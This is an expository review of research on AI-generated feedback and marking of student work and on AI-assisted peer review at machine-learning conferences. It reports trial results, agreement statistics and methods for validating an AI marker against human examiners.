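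Another weakness is that GPT-4o scored the drafts using the same method it had used to produce the suggestions, so a student who followed a suggestion was addressing the point in a way GPT-4o was likely to credit. A human expert checked 2,100 of GPT-4o's decisions on whether an essay met a rubric item and agreed with 84.6% of them. That is reassuring about the scores in general, but human marks for the final drafts would better test the effect of the suggestions.

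The AI suggestions did not save the assistants any time, but the assistants wrote more with them, averaging 286 words per essay instead of 157, and covered more of the rubric. Some said the suggestions helped them notice mistakes they would have missed. The result supports giving AI suggestions to markers who check them, but not sending the suggestions straight to students.

### Whether students learn more

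Students can improve an essay by following instructions without learning the material, so Lu and colleagues gave an optional test on the same economic ideas the day after the final draft was due. Students averaged 59% with AI-assisted feedback and 56% with ordinary feedback, which was not a significant difference. The researchers suggest that revising one essay gave students too little practice with each idea.

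Two other studies found that teacher feedback helped students more than AI feedback on technical work. In a study described in *Feedback Without the Wait* (2026), Pecuchova and colleagues compared AI feedback, teacher feedback and no feedback among 262 engineering students. The students often liked the AI and teacher feedback about equally, but teacher feedback led to larger gains on complex modelling tasks. *Assessing student perceptions and use of instructor versus AI-generated feedback* (2024) found that instructor feedback improved scores on a programming task more than AI feedback did. None of these tasks was an essay, so the results may not apply to writing.

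Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, are less conclusive than their averages suggest. *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback?* (Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues, 2025) pooled 41 studies with 4,813 students. Students performed 0.25 standard deviations better with AI feedback than with human feedback, but the plausible range ran from −0.11 to 0.60, so the average effect of AI feedback could be slightly worse or considerably better. Students' opinions favoured human feedback (−0.20), but that estimate was just as uncertain.

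Kaliisa and colleagues describe AI feedback as potentially as effective as human feedback, but their estimate is too uncertain to establish that the two are equal. Among the studies on language and writing, about 95% of the variation in results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. The average is therefore a poor prediction for any one course, especially since "human feedback" could come from a teacher or another student. About 30% of the studies were more than two years old when the team wrote, so many of the tools were far weaker than current models.

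*Can algorithm-based feedback help students to write better?* (2026) combines 33 studies from 2011 to 2024 on tools ranging from grammar checkers to ChatGPT. Automated feedback improved writing by 0.36 standard deviations overall, but little of the benefit carried over to new writing tasks. The effect of ChatGPT was not statistically significant, but the differences between types of tool were not significant either, so the analysis does not show that ChatGPT helps less than a grammar checker.

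*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 459 secondary school pupils wrote argumentative essays in English as a foreign language. Those who received feedback from a language model wrote revisions that were 0.19 standard deviations better than those of pupils who received none. In another trial, 269 trainee teachers justified a decision about a fictitious pupil. Feedback adapted to each trainee's answer led to slightly better justifications than feedback written in advance. Both effects were small, but they suggest that AI comments can help when a teacher has no time to write any.

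### A human reader or an earlier reply

Students and staff also value feedback for reasons that can't be measured from a revised draft. OpRaise held nine focus groups with 14 staff and 11 students. Participants described assessment as part of a "social contract", in which students put effort into their work and academics take it seriously. Some students said they would feel "cheated" if AI marked their work. A Manchester Met student worried that poor AI feedback might make students feel their work "hasn't been received by anyone of importance". A Cambridge student said that talking to a lecturer about an essay "almost inspires you to try better".

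Marking shows staff how students think and helps them decide what to teach, and they worried that doing less of it would weaken their skills. Steiss and colleagues raised a similar concern about schools, where a teacher who does not read the essays may miss a mistake that half the class is making. A group of 25 people is too small to show how common these concerns are, but more accurate AI comments would not remove them.

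The case for AI feedback is strongest when nobody else would comment in time. OpRaise suggests using it to give more frequent formative feedback to students who have little contact with academics. The experts in Steiss and colleagues' study took 20 to 25 minutes per essay, so 120 essays would take at least 40 hours. Steve Graham, one of the researchers, told The Hechinger Report that US teachers often assign too little writing because they lack time to respond to it. In Liu, Simion and colleagues' operating systems course, the assistants spent about 35 hours writing feedback for 143 students, while Llama took 1.8 hours on a local computer.

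AI feedback can be quick and still involve human checks if staff do the checking before students start. *Feedback Without the Wait* describes a university maths platform on which teaching staff approve a model solution in advance. The AI then compares each student's work with that solution and comments immediately. This suits maths better than essays, which rarely have a single solution for staff to approve.

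The six students whom Lo and colleagues interviewed had received feedback from both AI and teachers, and wanted to keep both. They liked the speed and coverage of the AI comments but found the teachers' comments more specific and relevant. The teacher who had assessed their work interviewed all but one of them, which may have made them kinder about the teachers. Still, having both offers some protection, because a teacher can catch a missing reference list after AI has praised the referencing, while a student who receives only the AI comment has to notice the mistake without help.

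## Overall ratings and live trials in peer review

Journals and conferences use reviews to choose papers as well as to improve them. At a machine-learning conference, each reviewer usually gives a paper an overall rating, and senior committee members then use the ratings and comments to decide whether to accept it. An AI reviewer can also rate papers, and comparing its ratings with the committee's decisions is easy because no expert has to check its comments, but this is a weak test of the AI reviewer.

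### Ratings of accepted and rejected papers

*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) compares AI ratings with the decisions on 300 papers submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference. The conference had rejected 100, accepted 100 as posters and chosen 100 for oral presentation, as it did with about one in 24 of all accepted papers. The researchers matched the three groups by topic and removed any sign of the decision. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then rated each paper once, without web access, on the conference's scale of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The table gives the median ratings.

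| Reviewer | Rejected papers | Posters | Oral papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers (average for each paper) | 4.0 | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

All three models gave accepted papers higher ratings than rejected ones, but none rated oral papers reliably higher than posters. Gemini was generous throughout and gave 16 rejected papers an 8, defined on the scale as "accept, good paper". No model gave a 0 or a 10, although people gave both. The models' narrower range resembles the compression of student marks.

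The models separated accepted from rejected papers less cleanly than the medians suggest. The published test statistics seem to fit samples of 100 accepted and 50 rejected papers, half the stated numbers. If those were the sample sizes, a randomly chosen accepted paper would outscore a randomly chosen rejected one 79% of the time with GPT-5.4, 75% with Claude and 69% with Gemini, compared with 92% for the human ratings. These figures count a tie as half a win.

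But the committee used those human ratings to make its decisions, so the ratings were bound to match the decisions. Each human figure is also an average over several reviewers and can fall between the steps of the scale, while each model gave a single rating in steps of two. Steps that large would often have hidden a small difference between an oral paper and a poster.

AI scores for published papers show a similar pattern. *Large language models for post-publication peer review* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on papers from H1 Connect, a website where invited experts recommend biomedical papers. From abstracts alone, GPT-5 could tell papers with at least three recommendations from papers with none 69% of the time, or up to 72% after seeing six labelled examples. Calling every paper "recommended" would have been right 53% of the time. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model,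 reached 84% after training on thousands of labelled abstracts. The models did much worse at predicting whether an expert had rated a recommended paper good, very good or exceptional. GPT-5 was right at most 41% of the time and the trained GPT-4o-mini 46%, compared with about 33% for guessing.

The first task was fairly easy because it left out papers with only one or two recommendations. It may also have measured something other than quality, since a paper can lack recommendations just because no expert on the site had read it. The second task was hard for reasons that have little to do with the models, as each rating came from one expert and an abstract may not contain what made the paper exceptional.

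### What human and AI reviewers criticise

Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez found that the AI reviewers more often criticised papers for not comparing their methods with existing ones, while human reviewers more often criticised computing costs.

Yang, Thelwall and He (2026), in *Beyond Human-Likeness*, made a larger comparison, using 46,748 human reviews of 11,560 papers from ICLR 2025. Gemma3-27B, a small open-weight model, wrote one review of each paper. On average, 45% of the human criticisms of a paper were about its ideas, contribution or awareness of limitations, compared with 38% of Gemma's. A larger share of Gemma's criticisms concerned procedures. Gemma more often explained why something was a weakness. It also more often asked authors to explain how parts of the study fitted together, while human reviewers more often pointed to a specific revision in their questions.

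The researchers then tried a prompt that told Gemma to concentrate on what expert reviewers care about, such as the importance of the problem and whether the evidence supports the claims. On 600 papers, the prompt barely changed what Gemma criticised, with the share of criticisms about ideas rising only from 38% to 41%. It did make the reviews sound more expert. The score for how fully Gemma argued each criticism rose from 1.8 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.6 for human reviewers. The share of questions that pointed to a revision fell from 36% to 31%, compared with 44% for human reviewers.

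Gemma also sorted the criticisms into these categories, but not very reliably. Its agreement with a person who checked 150 of them was only .31, after correction for chance, on whether a criticism gave an explicit reason. A second model, Qwen3-32B, agreed with the person much better (.73), and most of the main differences between human and AI reviews remained when it did the sorting. Neither model is close to the current leaders, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about reviews from newer systems.

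### When two committees review the same papers

NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, revisit the first experiment, which they ran in 2014. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, report the second, from 2021.

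| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees reviewed | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which they made different decisions | 26% | 23% |
| Different decisions expected if both chose at random | 38% | 35% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |

Another committee would therefore have rejected about half of the accepted papers. In 2021, the two committees reached opposite decisions on 24 papers, even though each committee was unanimous.

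These results make it hard to interpret how often an AI reviewer agrees with a conference's decisions. The 2021 committees made the same decision on 77% of papers, but a program that rejected every paper would also have matched either committee about 77% of the time, because that share of papers was rejected or withdrawn. Agreement on accepted papers is more informative, but even the second human committee accepted only about half of the papers that the first accepted. Agreement on ratings is also limited. The two committees' average ratings correlated at .59 in 2021, so even a flawless AI reviewer's ratings would correlate with one committee's average at only about √.59, or .77.

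The choice of the best papers was even noisier. One 2021 committee picked 29 of the papers for a talk or other special presentation and the other picked 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists, hardly more than chance would produce. If ICLR's choice of oral papers is similarly unstable, the failure of three AI models to reproduce it is very weak evidence about whether they can recognise excellent work.

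Cortes and Lawrence estimated where the disagreement comes from by splitting each reviewer's score into three parts:

score = quality that reviewers agree on + the reviewer's general severity + the reviewer's own opinion of the paper

After differences in severity were removed, the other two parts each accounted for about half of the remaining variation. A simulation using these estimates predicted that two committees would agree on about 63% of accepted papers. The real committees agreed on half, so the model may understate the disagreement, although the 2014 sample was too small to be sure.

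Even if the committees had agreed, they could have chosen the wrong papers. To check how well they had chosen, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how many citations the 2014 papers had seven years later. Reviewers' scores had no significant relation to citations among the 414 accepted papers, but higher scores went with more citations among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the conference was good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. The difference may arise partly because accepted papers all had fairly high scores, which leaves less variation to relate to citations. Citations are also only a rough measure of a paper's worth.

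### AI comments on reviewers' drafts at ICLR 2025

Live trials measure what people do with AI comments, so they do not need a correct verdict for comparison. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that commented on human reviews instead of papers. The system used Claude Sonnet 3.5 and looked for three faults: vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. It did not suggest new criticisms. Reviewers saw the comments privately about an hour after posting a review and could ignore them.

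The researchers randomly assigned papers so that none, half or all of their reviews would be eligible for feedback. Of 44,831 reviews, they selected 22,467, and 18,946 of those received comments. The system classed most of the rest as needing none. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received comments, compared with 9.4% of the reviews in the control group. This comparison slightly overstates the effect, because it leaves out selected reviews that were already good. The 5,031 revised reviews that had received comments make up 22.4% of all selected reviews, so the feedback raised the revision rate by at least 13 percentage points.

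Revised reviews grew by an average of 80 words. One reviewer had objected that a paper's theorems relied on a strong assumption. Prompted by an AI comment to explain why that was a problem, the reviewer cited two earlier papers that had managed without the assumption. Two researchers who did not know which version was which preferred the revised review in 89% of 100 pairs. The pairs came only from reviews in which the reviewer had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so the figure does not describe the average review that received feedback. Overall, reviewers adopted fewer than one in five suggestions.

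Random assignment makes it possible to measure effects later in the review process. Authors' replies to reviewers selected for feedback were 6% longer, and those reviewers' answers were 5.5% longer. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% for the others, a difference that chance could explain.

The trial is good evidence that AI comments can get reviewers to write more specific reviews. It does not show whether the criticisms in those reviews were right, because a mistaken criticism can be made longer and clearer without being corrected. The system also did little to correct such mistakes. It rarely told reviewers that they had misunderstood a paper, because its instructions required it to be certain and to provide a direct quotation.

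### An AI review for every paper at AAAI-26

For its 2026 meeting, AAAI, a large general conference on artificial intelligence, gave all 22,977 papers that went to full review in the main track a labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). The AI reviews had no scores or recommendations and replaced no human reviewer.

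GPT-5 wrote the reviews in under 24 hours for less than $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered. It examined each paper's argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance in five stages. It could search the web for related work and run code to check calculations. It then drafted a review, checked the draft against the paper and revised it. When the organisers checked the 1,356 citations in 100 of the reviews, they found one error, a real paper credited to the wrong venue.

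Authors and committee members could rate each review by agreeing or disagreeing with statements on a scale from −2 to 2. The table gives the published differences between the average ratings of AI and human reviews. A positive number favours the AI reviews.

| Aspect of the review | AI advantage (points) |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raising points the reader had not considered | +0.61 |
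| Suggestions on presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggestions on research design | +0.49 |
| Thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Avoiding technical errors of its own | −0.22 |
| Not overemphasising minor issues | −0.38 |

Overall, 53.9% of respondents said the AI reviews were useful and 20.2% said they were not. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found something a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed something a human would probably have caught. In written comments, the most common complaint about the pilot was that the AI judged papers' novelty and importance poorly.

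Only 2,009 of the survey's 5,834 responses were about AI reviews, so they covered at most 9% of those reviews. Authors supplied 575 of these, enough for at most one paper in 40. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that people with strong views may have been more likely to respond, and 57.8% of respondents said they had expected the AI reviews to be useful.

The mix of raters also differed. Authors gave 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews. If authors judge reviews of their own work more harshly than committee members do, this difference alone would make the human reviews look worse. Authors may also have resented human reviewers for scoring their papers and being able to get them rejected, whereas the AI reviews carried no scores.

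Respondents gave their opinion on whether a review had identified technical errors accurately, but nobody checked the errors. Kim, Yoon and colleagues had scientists rate individual criticisms, which gives better evidence of accuracy. The pilot also had no group of papers without AI reviews, so it cannot show whether the reviews changed any decisions. Only 13.8% of committee members said that an AI review had changed their view of a paper.

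Biswas and colleagues tested accuracy separately by planting 783 flaws in 120 papers from the previous year's conference. The full system caught 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single prompt. It found 76% of the correctness flaws but only 45% of the significance flaws, which fits the respondents' main complaint. The stage devoted to significance had found 53% of the significance flaws, so the system dropped some of them when it compiled its final review.

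### Banning or allowing AI at ICML 2026

Many reviewers already use AI, regardless of the official rules. For *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) worked with the machine-learning conference ICML, which randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to one of two policies. One banned language models, and the other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

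The choice of rule made almost no difference to acceptance rates (27.0% and 26.5%) or average scores (3.31 and 3.32). Reviews were 5.5% to 7.7% longer where the conference allowed AI, and senior reviewers rated them very slightly higher.

Because many reviewers broke the rule they were given, the trial measured the effect of the rule rather than the effect of using AI. In an anonymous survey with 1,486 responses, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model anyway. Of those with limited permission, 36.5% admitted at least one forbidden use. Respondents often blamed their workload or uncertainty about what was allowed.

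### The case for AI reviewers

The practical argument for using language models in peer review is that there are too many papers for the available reviewers. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, reports that submissions to AAAI roughly doubled in a year, to nearly 29,000, and that the committee tripled to 28,000 members. Early-career researchers do much of the reviewing unpaid. Verma doubts that machine evaluation is the remedy for this shortage and warns that it could harm science.

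Some advocates go further and argue that AI reviews are now better than human ones. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, used 124 draft papers from a Harvard service that pays chosen experts to review colleagues' work before journal submission. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same drafts under the same guidelines, then again with web search and a purpose-written prompt. GPT-5.5 judged the reviews, and former journal editors judged a sample without knowing which were AI-written. King and Worthington report that the AI reviews beat the human reviews on every criterion and made incorrect claims at about a third of the rate.

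That reverses the finding of Kim, Yoon and colleagues, whose experts rated the best human reviewers correct more often than the late-2025 models. A newer model may explain some of the change, but so may the use of an AI judge. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), an AI judge gave reviews by GPT and Qwen models nearly full marks on most criteria and scored them well above human reviews. King and Worthington anticipated this objection and rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to test whether style was swaying the judge. The editors' verdicts also do not depend on an AI judge. King and Worthington's result is therefore harder to dismiss than most, though they did not measure whether authors' revisions improved the papers.

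Other direct comparisons have produced conflicting results. King and Worthington cite a comparison of reviews of 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In another comparison, two editors of a cardiology journal, who did not know which reviews were written by AI, rated the AI reviews of 40 manuscripts above the human ones on five of seven criteria.

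The Harvard service told its reviewers to help the author rather than focus on whether the paper suited a particular journal, so King and Worthington's result is about improving drafts. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, accepts the result for that purpose but argues that publication decisions still need an accountable editor and human reviewers the editor trusts. James Zou, who worked on the ICLR trial, takes a similar view in Stanford HAI's *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026). He considers AI strongest on checkable errors, such as a number that differs between table and text, and weaker on novelty and significance.

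### The case against

The most basic objection to AI peer review does not depend on whether the AI's criticisms are correct. In *AI is not a peer, so it can't do peer review*, Bhardwaj (2026) argues that review is a conversation within a scientific community. A human reviewer has a stake in whether a finding is true, can change their mind in response to an author's argument, and can answer for a bad judgement. He asks, "What does it mean to persuade a bot?" and suspects that authors would put less effort into trying to persuade one.

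Bhardwaj's claim that much of what AI tools write is regurgitated training material is less well supported. AI reviewers have found flaws in unpublished code and in newly altered papers, which they could not have copied from anywhere. His worry about conversation also depends on how a conference uses AI. At ICLR, where AI comments went to human reviewers, authors and reviewers wrote slightly more to each other. Replacing human reviewers with AI might reduce that discussion, but neither the ICLR trial nor the AAAI pilot tested this.

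Bhardwaj's point about responsibility is stronger. Supporters usually promise that AI will assist and people will judge, but he argues that this boundary is easy to cross once a busy reviewer can paste in a draft. The ICML survey supports him, since more than a third of the reviewers with limited permission to use AI said they had broken the conference's written limits. Some AAAI respondents also feared that authors might start writing to please the AI reviewer, and that people who relied on it would become worse at reviewing.

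Yun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Position on LLM-Assisted Peer Review*, propose using AI to train reviewers and comment on their drafts, but not to write reviews. They concede that inexperienced reviewers might accept the AI's suggestions uncritically and that reviews might become more alike. At ICLR, most reviewers who received suggestions did not change their reviews, and those who revised adopted about two-thirds of the suggestions.

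## Checks that would show whether an AI marker can be trusted

A department that wants to use an AI marker has to test it on its own students' work. The same models, with the same prompts, marked psychology assignments much more accurately at Cambridge than at Manchester Met, and Corsi and colleagues conclude that validation elsewhere, "however rigorous, licenses nothing locally". A local test needs no specialist software, but needs a few hundred scripts that two people have marked independently.

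### Deciding what the AI marker will do

In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper from Ofqual, England's regulator of school and vocational qualifications, Williamson (2026) argues that the evidence should be stronger when more depends on the result and when AI has more influence over it. A department therefore has to decide how it will use AI before it decides how much evidence to require.

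If the AI marker only gives feedback on practice essays, the accuracy of its comments matters more than the exact mark. If it checks marks that an examiner has already given, a third reader can look at the scripts on which the two differ widely, and the department needs to know how often the examiner was wrong. If the third reader looks at 30 such scripts and changes 6 marks, that is five extra readings for each correction. Examiner mistakes that the AI misses leave students no worse off than they would be without it. An AI that marks first needs the most testing, because its errors reach students unless somebody catches them.

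The department should also decide how well the AI marker must perform before it sees any results. It might require that the AI's marks differ from an examiner's by no more than a second examiner's do, and that the AI pass at most one in twenty of the scripts that should fail. Otherwise the department will be tempted to choose whichever statistic looks best.

### Collecting scripts with two human marks

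A random sample of a class is a good start but usually contains few fails. Corsi and colleagues had only five Third-class assignments from Cambridge, and none were in the fifth of the assignments that the researchers used to choose prompts. A department should add scripts from just above and below the pass mark and from both ends of the scale, using earlier years if necessary. Relying on volunteers may produce too few weak scripts if weak students are less willing to take part. In AlGhamdi's course, 16 of 76 students declined AI marking or returned no form.

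Two examiners then mark every script without seeing any earlier mark, the AI's mark or each other's. Nagl cites evidence that second markers agree more with the first mark when they can see it, which would make human agreement look higher than it is.

The AI marker must not see earlier marks. Kortemeyer, Caspar and Horica (2025), in *Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam*, used image-editing software to remove the teaching assistants' coloured marks before GPT-5 read the scans. They left in most of the untidiness of a real exam, such as answers on the wrong page. This made the test more realistic, because GPT-5 saw only the pages meant for each problem and could miss work written elsewhere.

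Afterwards, the examiners can discuss the scripts they marked differently and agree a mark. The department should keep the original marks too, because only those show how far two examiners differ. For some scripts both marks will be defensible, and for those it is better to record a range. Nagl reports that when researchers allowed only one right answer in such cases, the AI judges they selected performed up to 31% worse.

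These checks take time. Marking 250 essays twice, at 20 minutes per marking, would take about 167 hours. Williamson suggests that AI marking may be more practical where similar tasks and students recur, because gathering the evidence is then worth the effort. A small module that changes its questions every year might never save as much time as the checks take.

### Choosing a prompt and testing it on other scripts

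The department can use about 50 of the 250 scripts, balanced across the degree bands, to choose a model and prompt, and keep the other 200 for the test, much as Corsi and colleagues did. The department should choose the prompt using answers to some questions and test it on answers to others, as Nagl advises, to find out whether the AI marker will work on next year's questions.

The check then fixes the model version, settings, prompt and rubric, and uses a separate session for each script. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026) found that earlier submissions in the same session biased the marks for reports in advanced software engineering courses. Kay and colleagues had suspected the same effect with bioscience essays.

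With two human marks for each script, the department can compare the AI marker with each examiner and the examiners with each other. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) has results of this kind for two computer science exams. On one, marked out of 35 before a bonus question, the published figures imply that the two human graders differed by an average of about 2.8 points. One AI model differed from them by 2.4 and 2.2 points, and from the average of their marks by 1.75. Averaging two marks cancels some of their error, so the fair comparison is between the graders' 2.8 and the model's 2.3, the average of its gaps from each grader. The model was still closer to the graders than they were to each other, by more than chance would readily explain.

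A small gap is not enough, however. At Nottingham and Manchester Met, a constant mark did almost as well as the AI markers, and it can even rival a second examiner. If two examiners are equally severe and their marks have reliability r, then

typical gap between two examiners = √(2 × (1 − r)) × standard deviation of marks

Here "typical" means the square root of the average squared gap. A marker that gives every script the average mark would typically be one standard deviation from an examiner's mark. With the law professors' reliability of .58, two professors typically differ by .92 standard deviations, so the constant mark is only slightly further from one professor's mark than a second professor's would be. If the reliability falls below .5, the constant mark is closer. The department therefore also needs a correlation or quadratic weighted kappa, which would reveal a marker that cannot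 tell scripts apart.

The department also needs the AI marker's average error in each degree band, to check for compression, where strong scripts are marked too low and weak ones too high. With only one examiner's marks, that examiner's own errors exaggerate any compression. With two sets of marks, the department can sort the scripts by examiner A's marks and measure the AI's error against examiner B's. For the scripts that A rated highest, B's marks will tend to be closer to the average than A's, as a perfect AI marker's would be. Any compression that remains comes from the AI, provided the examiners marked independently and to the same standard.

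### An example with 200 scripts

Suppose an AI marker gives these results on the 200 test scripts. The figures are invented, and the first column shows the results the examiners agreed on.

| Examiners' result | Scripts | Average AI error (points) | AI gave the same band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 30 | +4 | 12 |
| Third | 30 | +2 | 20 |
| Lower Second | 40 | 0 | 28 |
| Upper Second | 60 | −1 | 44 |
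| First | 40 | −3 | 22 |
| **All** | **200** | **0** | **126 (63%)** |

Overall, the AI marker is neither generous nor harsh, and its band agreement equals the best rate in Corsi and colleagues' study. If it also fails two of the scripts that deserve a Third, its pass-or-fail decision is right on 180 of the 200 scripts (90%), even though it passes 18 of the 30 students who should fail.

In a real class, where few students may deserve to fail, overall accuracy can hide wrong passes. If 30 students in 1,000 deserve to fail, a marker that passes everyone gives the correct result for 97% of students. A department should therefore report wrong passes as a share of the scripts that should fail, and wrong fails as a share of those that should pass. It needs both figures because a very harsh marker could catch every script that should fail while also failing many that should pass.

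The 63% is also less exact than it looks. For a share p of n scripts, the usual margin of error is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The AI marker's 63% agreement rate on 200 scripts has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 70%. If the two examiners agreed with each other on 68% of the scripts, the AI marker's five-point shortfall could easily be due to chance. Cutting the margin to 3 points would take about 1,000 scripts. Estimates for a single band are much rougher. The AI marker matched 22 of the 40 Firsts, or 55%, with a margin of about 15 points.

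The extra failing scripts also distort the overall agreement rate. In a class with 3% fails, 7% Thirds, 25% Lower Seconds, 45% Upper Seconds and 20% Firsts, the same band-by-band success rates would give an overall agreement of 67%. The department can correct for this by weighting each band by its share of a normal class.

Suppose a second AI marker correctly fails all 30 failing scripts. That is a much better result, but the marker may still miss some fails. A marker with a true miss rate of 5% would make no mistakes on 30 failing scripts 21% of the time (0.95³⁰), and one with a true miss rate of 10% would do so 4% of the time. The test can therefore rule out miss rates much above 10%, but not lower ones. When a marker misses no fails, dividing 3 by the number of failing scripts gives an approximate upper limit on its miss rate. To show that the rate is below 2%, a department would need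 about 150 failing scripts without a miss, and few departments have that many.

### Repeat runs, comments and new versions of the model

The AI marker should mark a sample of scripts several times, on different days. The most useful result is the number of scripts that change band or cross the pass mark. AlGhamdi describes a study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet's agreement with itself, corrected for chance, was .985 at the least random setting and .750 at a more random one. The repeat runs should therefore use the settings that staff will use.

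If students will see the comments, an examiner should check a sample of them against the scripts. AlGhamdi separated comments that explained a lost mark from those that confirmed a correct answer. Claude Code's explanations were accurate 92.8% of the time and its confirmations 97.8%. Students depend more on the explanations, and a single accuracy figure could obscure errors in them if most comments were confirmations.

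When the model changes, the department has to repeat the whole test. Nagl cites research in which updates changed an AI judge's severity by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale, or about 13 marks out of 100. Corsi and colleagues warn that a company can change a model's behaviour without announcing it. Exam boards have long mixed scripts with known marks into a marker's pile to catch anyone who has become harsher or more lenient, and a department could do the same with its AI marker. The department will also need fresh test scripts from time to time, because if staff keep adjusting a prompt until it passes on the same 200 scripts, the result no longer shows how well it will mark new work.

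### Changing a script to see how the mark responds

A few hundred ordinary scripts may not contain the faults that matter most. The department can add these faults to some scripts and compare the AI's marks before and after, much as researchers plant errors in papers to test AI reviewers. An examiner has to decide beforehand how far each mark should move. Because AI marks are so repeatable at fixed settings, 20 or 30 pairs of original and altered scripts may be enough to reveal a consistent effect.

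An examiner can add a serious error to a good script, for example by multiplying a drug dose by ten or resting a legal argument on a repealed statute, and leave everything else unchanged. If the department would fail a student for that error, the AI marker should fail the script too. This is worth testing because GPT-4o gave high marks to the failed Polish judgments.

One check is to give the AI marker a correct answer that uses a different method from the model solution. For example, a physics examiner could solve a problem using conservation of energy where the model solution uses forces. The mark should be the same as for the expected method. In a related check, the examiner makes a mistake early on and then works correctly from it. In the calculus exam, one student made a sign error and then worked correctly from the wrong result. The teaching assistant gave credit for the later step,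 but GPT-5 did not, and it was generally unable to award such credit.

To test whether **length or style** affects the AI's mark, someone rewrites the script with longer sentences or pads it with repetition, and an examiner checks that the content is the same. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used changes of this kind to test a Llama model and Qwen 2.5 72B, both well behind current models. Informal language and non-native phrasing lowered their scores for essays but had little effect in mathematics. Both models gave nearly full marks to most of the mathematics answers whatever the wording, so that result is only limited reassurance. Some loss of marks for style may be fair if the assignment also assesses writing, so the examiner should decide this before running the check.

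Nagl also suggests some simpler checks. An empty answer, an answer to a different question and a copy of the question should all score close to zero. The score should fall when the decisive reason is deleted from an argument, and it should not rise when an invented source is added. Text inside an answer can also sway an AI marker, so the department should test for that. An AI marker that passes all these checks may still have faults that nobody thought to test for.

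### Sending uncertain work to people

An AI marker can be unreliable on some scripts as long as a rule can pick out the doubtful ones for a person to mark. Kortemeyer and colleagues tested such a rule at ETH Zurich on handwritten answers from 342 first-year calculus students. GPT-5 and teaching assistants marked the answers with the same rubric. When no scripts were referred to a person, the AI and human totals had an R² of .85, equivalent to a correlation of about .92, though a few totals were far apart. The team considered this good enough for low-stakes feedback but not for an exam that counts.

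Their rule refers marks that look surprising. From all the AI marks, a statistical model estimates each student's ability and each rubric item's difficulty, and then predicts the student's score on the item, from 0 to 1:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))

Here θ is the student's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is how sharply the item separates strong students from weak ones. The "risk" of accepting an AI mark is the mark's distance from this expected score. When the team accepted every mark with a risk of up to .3, people had to mark only 19% of the items, and R² rose to .89.

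The formula can leave weaker students with marks that are too low. Suppose GPT-5 wrongly gives 0 for a correct answer. If the student's expected score was .9, the risk is .9 and a person checks the mark. If the expected score was .2, the 0 is close to the expected score, so the risk is only .2 and the mistake stands.

A stricter version of the rule avoids this by also having people mark every item to which GPT-5 gave little or no credit. With the risk limit lowered to .2, R² rose to .95, but people had to mark about 70% of the items. The human totals then left 5% of the variation in the AI totals unexplained, down from 15%, which cuts the typical scatter from about 39% to 22% of the standard deviation. *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (Cvengros and Kortemeyer, 2025) used the same measure of risk. Kortemeyer and colleagues report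 that the AI could mark a larger share of that exam than in calculus.

A newer model needed much less help. Kortemeyer (2026), in *What a difference two years make*, had GPT-6 Astra mark 252 students' scripts from a thermodynamics exam that older systems had already marked. R² for the whole exam was .94 with no referral, compared with .46 for a system from 2024 and at most .48 for one from 2025. On a question that asked for a diagram, R² rose from almost zero in 2024 to .80. The new system also read the original pages instead of a transcription and used a more detailed rubric, so the improvement may not be entirely due to the model.

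GPT-6 Astra could also recommend human review, for example when it could not read the handwriting or found two conflicting final answers. Excluding every part of the exam flagged this way left 62.8% of the marking decisions and raised R² to .98. For the problem that included the diagram, only 45.7% remained. Kortemeyer warns that leaving 62.8% of the decisions to the model does not mean saving 62.8% of the marking time, since a person who checks one step may have to read the work around it.

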